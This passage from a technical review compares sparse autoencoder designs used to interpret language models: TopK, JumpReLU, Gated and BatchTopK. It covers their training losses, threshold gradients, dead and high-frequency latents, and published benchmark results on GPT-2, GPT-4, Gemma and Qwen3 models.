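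The unnamed model is probably GPT-4 or a smaller relative, since the errors are in the same range as those in the paper's other GPT-4 comparison. That comparison repeats the last row and agrees with it, though Gao and colleagues say they are less confident in those runs.

Gao and colleagues conclude that TopK performed best overall. TopK and Gated SAEs had comparable reconstruction error, so TopK's advantage over Gated SAEs rests on the model-loss results. At equal error, the parts of the activation that a TopK SAE missed seem to have mattered less to the language model's predictions than the parts a Gated SAE missed. Gao and colleagues do not explain why.

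The baselines look reasonably strong. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for each design and trained the baselines for at least 38 billion tokens in total. Their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small used the 2023 recipe with resampling, but all the baselines on GPT-4 used the penalty warm-up and length-weighted penalty from Anthropic's April recipe. Dead latents are unlikely to explain the gap, because the baselines had about as few as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. The weakest comparison is with one version of ProLU, which never exceeded an L0 of 25 on GPT-2 small, however weak the penalty.

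TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with width. At an L0 of 128, error fell as width increased for both designs, but it fell more steeply for TopK over widths of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. If this trend continues, a comparison at one modest width understates TopK's benefit for a larger SAE, but the tested widths are far below 16 million latents.

Because k fixes L0 exactly, Gao and colleagues could also fit a formula for how the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 depends on width n and on k:

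error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, but the second does not depend on width. Putting two values of k into the formula gives approximately these normalised errors:

| k | 8,192 latents | 131,072 latents | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

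Doubling the width reduces the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The floor in the last column is odd, because a dictionary of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly. The formula fitted substantially better with a floor, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. They suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise, which extra latents capture very slowly. If so, the floor describes practical widths and is not a true limit. The formula applies only when k is well below the number of entries in the activation.

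### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic's June 2024 notes comparing Gated and standard SAEs also cover TopK. At a given L0, TopK SAEs had clearly lower squared error than standard SAEs and similar results to Gated SAEs. Anthropic initialised the encoder and decoder with matching weights in both the Gated and TopK SAEs but used nothing like the AuxK loss, so the gain in reconstruction does not depend on that loss. The results agree with OpenAI's error curves, which makes it more likely that Gated and TopK SAEs have about the same squared error at a given L0.

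Anthropic's TopK SAE had more latents that fired frequently than the Gated SAE, even when it used fewer latents per token. With k = 20, 54 latents fired on more than 1% of tokens, and with k = 50, 261 did, compared with 8 in the Gated SAE at an L0 of 37.

Gao and colleagues also saw very frequent latents. In all their TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, the two most frequent latents tracked position in the text. One, active on about 40% of tokens, fired more towards the end of the passage, and the other, active on about 35%, fired more towards the beginning. The activations have 768 entries, and at k = 512 many latents fired constantly. An SAE with k this large can reconstruct well without finding sparse concepts, by learning the few hundred directions that explain the most variance, much as principal component analysis does. Signs of this appeared from around k = 256.

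The curve alone would not show such a solution. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues also scored their SAEs with probes, explanations and ablations, and Anthropic had people rate a sample of latents.

### The refinement test for shrinkage

Without an L1 penalty there should be no shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues devised a way to check. They run a trained SAE on some activations and record which latents are active on each token. They then keep that selection and the decoder fixed and adjust the active latents' values to minimize reconstruction error, keeping them nonnegative. If the SAE shrinks its latents, this adjustment should increase their values. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, it would raise the value from 0.5 to 1.

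Refinement can increase a latent's activation on one token and decrease it on the next, unlike the "rescale and shift" adjustment in the Gated SAE experiments.

Refinement increased the activations of ReLU SAEs on average, while those of TopK SAEs changed less and showed no tendency to grow or shrink. It still noticeably improved both designs' reconstructions and the language model's predictions.

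Even without shrinkage, TopK activations can be too large or too small, because a single pass through the encoder doesn't account for overlaps between directions. Suppose two active concepts each have strength 1 and their directions have an inner product of 0.2. If the encoder is the decoder's transpose, each pre-activation is 1.2, and refinement lowers both to 1. With an inner product of −0.2, each pre-activation is 0.8, and refinement raises both to 1. These errors can average out over many tokens, unlike those from an L1 penalty, which pushes all activations toward zero.

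Refinement closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest must come from which latents the SAE activates or from the directions in its dictionary. The "rescale and shift" experiment had supported the same conclusion.

### A reproduction with known features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), by an independent researcher, repeated the refinement test in a setting where the correct features are known. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 numbers. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, and the loss weighted some features more heavily than others. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the 8 numbers, with three runs at each setting.

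A feature counts as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's true direction, ignoring sign. The table gives the averages.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.0017 | 53% |
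| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK has the better sparsity–reconstruction curve throughout, but it clearly recovers more features only at an L0 of about 4. Raising k from 4 to 13 cuts the error by a factor of more than 30, while recovery falls from 100% to 11%. This makes sense because an average input contains only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features, so even k = 4 is more than it needs. With nine or more latents, an SAE can rebuild a list of 8 numbers from many different sets of directions, so low error is then weak evidence that it has found the right ones.

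Bal ran the refinement test on one L1 SAE and one TopK SAE, each with an L0 of about 4. In the L1 SAE, refinement removed 91.2% of the squared error and raised the activations by 22.5% on average. In the TopK SAE, it removed 64.8% of the error and left the average activation almost unchanged (−0.05%). Gao and colleagues found changes in the same direction.

The 91% is relative to the L1 SAE's own error, not to the gap between the two designs. Applying both percentages to the average errors in the table would leave about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, so the L1 SAE would have the lower error. This is a rough estimate, because the refined SAEs were single runs on a separate batch and the L1 SAE had a slightly higher L0 (4.23 against 4.00). But it suggests that nearly all of TopK's lead in reconstruction in this toy setting came from the sizes of the activations, unlike in the language-model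 results. The L1 SAE still recovered fewer features than TopK.

Bal also presented each feature alone 500 times to check whether the recovered features activated their matching latents. In a second round of training with fixed random settings, the k = 4 SAE again recovered all 22 features, but the matching latents for two of them never fired, even though the latents' directions matched the features' almost perfectly. In both cases the toy network had stored two features as opposite ends of one direction. The SAE learned a single latent for that direction, which could fire only for the positive end. Because the recovery measure ignores sign, it counted both features as recovered by the same latent.

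The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of recovered features in a badly trained SAE are inert in this way. It comes from the first k = 13 SAE, where 17 of the 22 best matches never fired. But few of those matches were close enough to count as recovered, and Bal identifies only one recovered feature among the 17. In the second round, 18 features counted as recovered at k = 13, and 3 of them had silent latents. Recovery at this setting rose from about 11% to 82%, which Bal attributes to training converging to different weights. Recovery varied so much between runs that the figures for high k are unreliable, and results from a toy model with 8 dimensions are weak evidence about rates in a language model.

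Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using sets of prompts for 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a matching latent, even with the similarity threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents never fired on its concept.

### Changing k after training

A TopK SAE can run with a different number of active latents than the k it was trained with. Gao and colleagues varied this number, k′, in trained SAEs. Below k, reconstruction improves steadily as latents are added, largest first. It continues to improve slightly past k and then gets substantially worse, although the language model's own predictions worsen less. Makhzani and Frey had also found a small benefit from using slightly more than k hidden units at test time, for image classification.

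Gao and colleagues interpret the decline as overfitting to k. During training, a latent outside the top k on a token has no effect on the output, so nothing corrects its pre-activation there. It can keep a leakage of 0.3, for example, without increasing the loss, as long as k others rank higher. When k′ is large enough to include this latent, the leakage is added to the reconstruction.

Their solution, Multi-TopK, trains the SAE at two values of k at once:

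loss = error with k latents + ⅛ · error with 4k latents

For k = 32, the second term measures the reconstruction with 128 active latents, so the latents ranked 33rd to 128th also receive a gradient and have to be useful when they're active. With this loss, the reconstruction no longer gets worse as k′ rises, but the error at k itself is slightly higher.

A fixed threshold can also replace TopK selection after training, so that the number of active latents varies from token to token. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the threshold works as well as TopK selection if the average number of active latents is below the training k, but worse if it is above. For Multi-TopK SAEs, the two methods perform almost identically at every sparsity level.

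Gao and colleagues applied the same replacements to ReLU SAEs. Training with a weak L1 penalty and then adding TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. This supports the earlier objection that the Gated comparison should have included ReLU SAEs with their weakest activations pruned. Some of the ReLU design's disadvantage comes from weak activations, which a researcher can prune without retraining.

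A threshold added after training has to work with weights that were trained with TopK selection. Gao and colleagues list this selection rule as one limitation of their design because it forces every token to use exactly k latents. They would prefer to constrain only the average number of latents per token.

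## JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, July 2024

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Jumping Ahead*, which gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The training loss penalises L0 directly instead of using L1 as a proxy.

### One threshold per latent

The activation function JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation z unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise:

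JumpReLU(z) = z where z > θ, and 0 elsewhere

The function is older than its use in language-model SAEs. It appeared in work on autoencoders in 2015 and got its name in 2019 from a defence against adversarial attacks. In the SAE it replaces the ReLU, and the decoder stays the same:

f = JumpReLU(W(x − c) + b)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

The new penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, however strong the activation. If the true activation is 1, an active latent with activation f has a loss of (1 − f)² + λ, which is smallest at f = 1, so the penalty causes no shrinkage. Halving the activations and doubling the length of the decoder vectors doesn't lower the penalty either, because the number of active latents stays the same.

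A Gated SAE with tied weights can compute the same function as a JumpReLU SAE. Its gate opens when W_gate(x − c) exceeds −b_gate, and at that point the magnitude path outputs the JumpReLU threshold, b_mag − exp(r_mag) · b_gate. In the earlier Gated example, with a gate bias of −0.5, a magnitude bias of 0 and a scale of 1, the threshold is 0.5. Any difference in performance between the two designs must therefore come from how they are trained.

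### Why the threshold has no gradient on a single input

If a latent's pre-activation on a token is 0.6, the latent is active only when the threshold is below 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents on that token, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that training aims to reduce the expected loss, the average over all inputs, and that this average has a slope. The loss on each input jumps at a different threshold, so the jumps merge into a smooth curve when averaged over enough inputs.

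For example, suppose raising the threshold from 0.500 to 0.501 switches a latent off on 40 tokens in every million. The latent had reduced squared error on those tokens by an average of 0.30, and λ is 0.25. Switching it off adds 0.30 to the loss and removes the penalty of 0.25, for an average net increase of 0.05 on each of the 40 tokens. The average loss over all tokens rises by 40 × 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.000002. Dividing by the threshold increase of 0.001 gives a slope of 0.002.

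The general formula is

slope = (mean of I − λ) · p(θ)

I = 2θ · d·(x − x̂)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and p(θ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold. The mean covers only inputs whose pre-activation equals θ. In the example, p(θ) is 0.04 and the bracketed term is 0.05, so their product is again 0.002.

The derivation treats a latent exactly at its threshold as half on. If the latent's decoder direction has length one, I is the amount by which letting the latent fire reduces the squared error in this borderline case, and λ is the penalty for firing. When I is larger than λ, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold; when λ is larger, it raises the threshold. The density matters because moving the threshold has little effect when few inputs lie near it.

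The threshold settles where a borderline activation removes exactly λ of squared error. In the simplest case, the pre-activation equals the concept's true strength and the other latents reconstruct everything else perfectly. An activation of size z then removes z² of error, so the threshold is √λ, or 0.5 when λ = 0.25. A concept of strength 1 is reconstructed at full strength, but one of strength 0.4 is dropped because it would reduce the error by only 0.16. So the L0 penalty still removes weak concepts, even though it doesn't shrink strong ones.

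### Estimating the slope from nearby inputs

Almost no pre-activation in a batch of real activations equals the threshold exactly, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use inputs in a narrow window around it. They do this with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the step function's true gradient of zero with a substitute gradient during training. They count the training of the Perceptron, a 1950s neural network, as an early instance of this method.

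The loss contains two functions that jump at the threshold, so each needs a substitute derivative with respect to θ. With a window of width ε centred on θ, these are:

for JumpReLU(z): −θ/ε if z is inside the window, and 0 outside

for the count of active latents: −1/ε if z is inside the window, and 0 outside

When the threshold passes a pre-activation, the latent's output drops from θ to 0 and the count drops from 1 to 0. The substitutes spread each drop evenly over a distance of ε. For a batch of N inputs, the chain rule then gives

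estimated slope = (sum of I − λ over the inputs in the window) / (N · ε)

This calculation is a form of kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely samples fall around a point by counting those nearby. Here it also averages the benefit of firing on those samples. The straight-through estimator therefore approximates the true gradient of the expected loss, so it has a firmer basis than many substitute gradients.

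If ε is too small, the estimate is noisy. With the density of 0.04 from the example, a batch of 4,096 tokens and ε = 0.001, the window contains 0.16 inputs on average. About 85% of batches provide no information about this threshold, and the rest produce a large, erratic gradient. With an ε ten times smaller, only about one batch in 60 provides information, and each of those gradients is ten times larger.

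If ε is too large, the estimate is biased. A window of width 0.4 centered on a threshold of 0.5 would run from 0.3 to 0.7, so it would include the leakage at 0.3, which should clearly stay off, and activations near 0.7, which may be clear cases for staying on. The estimate would be steadier, but it would no longer measure the benefit in borderline cases.

The DeepMind team found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites after they scaled the activations to a mean squared length of one. They suspect there are more principled ways to choose ε. Changing the shape of the window to a triangle or a bell curve gave similar results.

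Only the thresholds receive this substitute gradient, so the L0 penalty has no effect on the encoder and decoder weights. Those are trained only on the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE. One of the researchers wrote in the comments on the team's announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, that they had also tried substitute gradients for the other weights, with worse results.

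The same comment describes an experiment in which the team kept JumpReLU but replaced the L0 penalty with L1. The sparsity–reconstruction curve got worse and was "definitely not significantly better than Gated", though the researcher was writing from memory and gave no figures. The result makes sense if the JumpReLU and Gated encoders are equivalent, and it suggests that JumpReLU's advantage over Gated comes from penalising L0 directly.

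### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, the feed-forward output and the attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. They trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, by which point its training curve had levelled off. At each of the nine sites, they varied λ or k to trace the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They measured reconstruction mainly by the increase in the language model's loss, and also reported normalised error.

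JumpReLU SAEs had a smaller increase in loss than Gated SAEs at any given L0. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. The paper's announcement called the design "(narrowly) state of the art", and the paper called it a "mild improvement" over existing methods. That judgement was also based on training efficiency, since JumpReLU needs neither the second decoder pass of a Gated SAE nor the partial sorting of a TopK SAE, and it has no auxiliary loss.

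The TopK baseline was reasonable. It included the AuxK loss, which slightly improved reconstruction. The team used a faster, approximate version of the selection step after checking that it performed about as well as the exact one. They left out ProLU because OpenAI had already found it weaker than Gated and TopK.

But JumpReLU's lead over TopK is small enough that tuning could account for some of it. The DeepMind team used the same learning rate and optimiser settings for every design, and chose the optimiser's low momentum partly because it gave slightly better curves for JumpReLU. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had tried several learning rates for each design. The advantage over Gated is more certain, although it also comes from a single language model. The DeepMind team reports very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models but has not published them.

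Two SAEs with the same L0 can also differ in how evenly their active latents affect the model's output. To measure this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues weighted each active latent by its estimated effect on the model's score for the correct next token. They then calculated how many equally important latents would give the same spread, and divided that by the number of active latents. For example, if four latents have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total effect, their spread matches that of about 2.6 equally important latents, so the ratio is 0.64. For all three designs, the effect became more evenly spread as L0 rose, most strongly for TopK. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs behaved almost identically except in the residual stream at layer 31. The researchers warn against interpreting this as a difference in the quality of the latents.

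### Dead latents and a better Gated loss

In this comparison, a latent counted as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million. The team measured firing rates on 10,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 10 million tokens, so a dead latent hardly fired at all in the sample.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had few dead latents at every layer tested. The TopK SAEs used the AuxK loss to revive dead latents, but the JumpReLU SAEs had no equivalent. A JumpReLU latent whose pre-activation never comes near its threshold gets no gradient, so it can't recover on its own. The rest of the training recipe may partly explain the low count. Thresholds started at only 0.001, the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, and λ rose gradually from zero over the first 40 million tokens. Anthropic's similar April 2024 recipe for ReLU SAEs had also left few latents dead.

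Gated SAEs with their original loss did much worse at layer 20, where about 40% of latents were dead despite resampling. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained Gated SAEs with a modified loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of ReLU(π) · ‖d‖) + ‖x − (D·ReLU(π) + c)‖²

The penalty now multiplies each gate value by the length of its decoder direction, as in Anthropic's recipe, and the third loss term uses the live decoder instead of a frozen copy. Gated SAEs trained this way reached a similar balance of sparsity and reconstruction and did not need resampling to prevent dead latents. The original training method therefore caused the dead latents at layer 20, which are little evidence of a problem with gating itself.

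In an earlier ablation on the single-layer model GELU-1L, unfreezing the decoder had made Gated SAEs worse, but it did no visible harm on a much larger model with the length-weighted penalty. Because the team changed both parts of the loss together, we can't tell whether the new penalty removed the harm or whether the harm is specific to the small model.

### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

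The three designs differ more clearly in their high-frequency latents. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, though JumpReLU never had noticeably more than TopK. The sparsest SAEs had almost none of these latents, and even in the least sparse ones they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

These latents make up a larger share of the active latents than this percentage suggests. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79. If each of these fires on at least 10% of tokens, together they supply at least about 8 of the active latents on an average token, and if each fires on half of all tokens, they supply nearly 40. All the SAEs in this part of the comparison had an L0 below 100, so these few latents could be a large part of those active on any given token.

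Lowering the cut-off to 1% of tokens changes the ranking. Gated SAEs had about as many latents above this cut-off as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. At an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small, separate group of very frequent latents. The Gated SAE lacked this group but had more latents that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

Anthropic had already suggested in June 2024 that frequent latents are a common result of reducing shrinkage. It had also seen them with a penalty that levels off as activations grow. The difference between the L1 and L0 penalties may explain why. L1 grows with activation strength, so a latent that fires strongly on half of all tokens adds a large penalty. L0 adds the same λ for each firing, however strong, so a strong latent that removes a lot of error on many tokens can lower the total loss even though it fires often.

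Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of these high-frequency latents, but noted that it might also remove JumpReLU's advantage. They conjectured that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best sparsity–reconstruction curve that an SAE can reach without such latents. JumpReLU and TopK would then get their better curves from the latents that people find hardest to interpret.

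### Penalising frequency

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested such a change. They started from the fact that L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies of all latents. The L0 penalty therefore doesn't distinguish between one latent that fires on half of all tokens and 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. If ω is a latent's firing frequency in a batch, their penalty is

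λ · (sum of ω · (1 + ω/ω₀))

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the frequency ω and becomes important as ω approaches ω₀, a scale chosen by the researcher. Values of 0.1 and 0.01 were tried for ω₀. The table shows the penalty, in units of λ, for three sets of latents, each set contributing a total of 0.5 to L0.

| Latents | L0 penalty | With ω₀ = 0.1 | With ω₀ = 0.01 |
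|---|---|---|---|
| One firing on 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| Ten firing on 5% each | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 500 firing on 0.1% each | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.55 |

Penalizing only the squared frequency would be simpler, but rare latents would then incur almost no penalty. Latent frequencies would cluster around the average, with few very rare or very frequent latents. Keeping the ordinary L0 term leaves the distribution of low-frequency latents largely unchanged.

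Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU loss but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

This result counts against the conjecture about Gated SAEs. If they were close to the best curve possible without high-frequency latents, removing those latents should have brought JumpReLU back to roughly the Gated curve, but JumpReLU lost only part of its lead. The test covers one layer of one model, so the conjecture could still hold elsewhere.

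The experiment does not establish that removing these latents makes a better dictionary. Smith and colleagues had not tested the new SAEs on tasks such as probing or steering. They also warn that the penalty may simply split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The table shows that the penalty strongly favors such splitting. With ω₀ = 0.1, replacing one latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten that fire on 5% each cuts the penalty by three quarters, although L0 is unchanged. They add that Gated SAEs might also be splitting latents, which would fit with their surplus of latents that fire on 1% to 10% of tokens.

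One commenter objected that frequent latents might represent something real. A model could use a small set of directions on nearly every token, and an SAE would then need frequent latents to describe them. Splitting up those latents would make the dictionary a less faithful description of the model, even if interpretability scores improved. A DeepMind researcher agreed that this was plausible and said the team had shared the penalty as an idea to build on. The researcher also argued that an ad hoc training method is acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. The commenter doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

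The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) supports the objection. It found that most high-frequency latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. Each latent can represent only one sign, so an SAE would produce such pairs if the model used one direction on most tokens, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The two position latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small may be an example. The paper also found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different high-frequency latents that covered the same subspace. This suggests that the subspace belongs to the language model and that the SAE divides it somewhat arbitrarily. If so, high-frequency latents could be hard to interpret individually and still carry information the model uses.

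### Adoption in public SAE suites

DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs released in 2024 for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers rely on collections like this one, and DeepMind's choice of design affects their experiments as well as its own.

Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs again use JumpReLU with ε = 0.001 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The main sparsity penalty keeps L0 near a chosen target, and a second one penalises high-frequency latents. With an aggressive setting, the second penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The paper does not compare these SAEs with identical ones trained without the second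 penalty, so it does not estimate how the penalty affects reconstruction. The training method rules out frequent latents, which matters to anyone using these SAEs to study directions that a model uses on most tokens.

Researchers outside Google have also used JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The SAEs cover three sites in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Like DeepMind, the team used ε = 0.001 and a target for L0, but they chose a higher learning rate and larger batches.

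In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, attention-output SAEs with 65,000 latents restored the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0. One would normally expect a wider dictionary to do better. He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries broke stable features into narrower, less consistent ones, but they do not test this.

Neither collection provides independent evidence that JumpReLU is the better design. McDougall and colleagues and He and colleagues both justify choosing it by citing earlier findings of a slight Pareto improvement. By 2025 the DeepMind team had also become less interested in looking for a better design. The Gemma Scope 2 paper lists circuit analysis and debugging strange model behaviour as more promising uses of the team's time than basic research into new SAE architectures.

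Researchers with less computing power may have found the original training method harder to use. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes JumpReLU SAEs as rarely used in practice and very difficult to train. In its author's experience, training takes about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely falls and raising the sparsity penalty seems to have no effect, so the run appears to be failing. The author never got the method to work in a toy model.

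DeepMind's settings may partly explain the slow start. The training code stores the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, and uses a learning rate of 0.00007. The optimiser changes a stored value by at most about that amount per step on average. Raising a threshold from its starting value of 0.001 to 0.05 means increasing its logarithm by 3.9, which takes at least 56,000 steps, or about 230 million tokens, even if every step goes in the same direction. The steps are noisy because few inputs fall inside the window, so the real figure should be considerably higher. This delay hardly matters in a run of 8 billion tokens, but it could take up most of a small run.

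Anthropic published an alternative training method in January 2025, in its notes *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*. As with its earlier notes, it asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The forum post recommends this version and argues that JumpReLU should in theory be better than BatchTopK, the most similar design. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole dictionary.

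## BatchTopK sparse autoencoders, December 2024, and what the four designs share

TopK activates the same number of latents on every token. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but with its standard loss a researcher cannot set the average in advance. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed a design that fixes the average but lets the number vary between tokens. Gao and colleagues had said they would prefer this to TopK's rule.

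### Selecting across a batch

During training, BatchTopK pools the pre-activations of all latents across a batch of n tokens, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the AuxK term, as in a TopK SAE.

Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains two tokens, A and B. Four latents have decoder directions of length one at right angles to each other, and each pre-activation equals the true strength of its concept. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the discarded values.

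| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| Total squared error | | 9.05 | 0.30 |

Both methods use four active latents in total, but BatchTopK keeps the 3 on token A and drops the 0.5 on token B. TopK does the reverse, which accounts for nearly all of its error.

As a result, token B's error rises from 0.01 to 0.26, or from under 1% of its activation vector's squared length to about 21%. BatchTopK compares raw values across tokens, so it favours tokens with long activation vectors and can drop a faint but important concept from a token with a short one. Rescaling all activations to the same length before training would reduce this effect.

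### One threshold after training

Batch selection is awkward once the SAE is in use, because a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Token B has one active latent when it shares a batch with A. Paired with a token whose pre-activations are all zero, it would have three. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection step after training with a fixed threshold:

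θ = mean over batches of the smallest positive activation that survives selection

In the batch of A and B, the smallest surviving activation is 1. If it were 0.6 in a second batch, θ would be 0.8. With that threshold, A has three active latents and B has one, whatever else is in the batch.

With a fixed threshold, L0 is no longer exactly k, because the number of pre-activations above the threshold depends on the text. It should stay close to k on text like the training data. With k = 32 and 12,288 latents, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million values in a batch of 4,096 tokens, so the cut-off should differ little from one batch to the next.

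### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens of web text and set k to 16, 32 or 64 for BatchTopK and TopK. For JumpReLU, they chose three values of λ per model that brought L0 close to those values of k. The dictionaries for GPT-2 ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and those for Gemma had 16,384. The table compares BatchTopK with each of the other two designs.

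| Model | Rival | Normalised error | Increase in model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | Lower at every k, and mostly lower across widths | Lower at every k, and mostly lower across widths |
| GPT-2 Small | JumpReLU | Lower at every k | Lower at every k |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | Lower at every k | Lower at every k |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | Lower at every k | Lower only at k = 16 |

In the last row, at k = 32 and k = 64, BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma's activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but Gemma predicted the next token better from JumpReLU's reconstructions. JumpReLU presumably preserved more of what later layers use, despite its larger overall error. Similarly, in OpenAI's earlier comparison, TopK and Gated SAEs had comparable reconstruction errors but different effects on the model's loss. The ranking of designs can therefore depend on the measure of fidelity, even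 before anyone examines the latents.

BatchTopK's advantage over TopK is better supported than its comparison with JumpReLU, because BatchTopK and TopK differ only in the selection step and were trained under the same settings. The JumpReLU baseline is harder to judge because JumpReLU thresholds can take a long time to settle, and it was trained on 1 billion tokens, compared with the 8 billion DeepMind used, though at a learning rate about four times higher. The experiments also cover only one layer of each model.

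Bussmann and colleagues counted the active latents on each token to check that the number varied under BatchTopK. Some tokens had only one and others had more than 80. A peak at the low end of the distribution came from the beginning-of-sequence token. Its activation contains little information, but TopK would still use k latents to reconstruct it.

The marker is a clear example, but it can't explain much of the gain. With passages of 128 tokens and k = 32, using one latent on the marker instead of 32 frees 31 latents, about a quarter of a latent for each remaining token. Most of the benefit must come from differences between ordinary tokens. Bussmann and colleagues see the wide spread as support for their hypothesis that tokens contain varying numbers of concepts. The spread alone is weak evidence, since the selection rule gives more latents to any token with large pre-activations. The lower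 error is better evidence, because it shows that moving latents between tokens helps.

They did not test whether people could interpret the latents. They expected little change from TopK because the two designs are so similar.

### Setting JumpReLU's L0 in advance

Bussmann and colleagues call the need to search over λ a major drawback of JumpReLU. They add that DeepMind, in its own evaluation, picked the SAEs closest to the desired L0 and so compared SAEs with significantly different L0s. They left JumpReLU out of their comparison across widths for the same reason.

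The JumpReLU paper had already described a way round this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one that is smallest at a chosen target:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents / target − 1)²

With a target of 32, a token with 40 active latents and a token with 24 each incur a penalty of 0.0625λ. This penalty trains the thresholds through the same substitute gradient as before. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, the SAEs had L0s close to their targets and about the same sparsity–reconstruction curve as SAEs trained with the standard loss.

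The objection therefore applies to the standard JumpReLU loss but not to the design, and both Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3 SAEs used a target for L0. However, the formula in the paper penalizes each token's count separately, so taken literally it may discourage the variation between tokens that JumpReLU allows and TopK does not. With a target of 32, two tokens with 16 and 48 active latents each incur a penalty of 0.25λ, even though their average meets the target. Applying the penalty to the average count over a batch would avoid this.

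### The same encoder, trained in different ways

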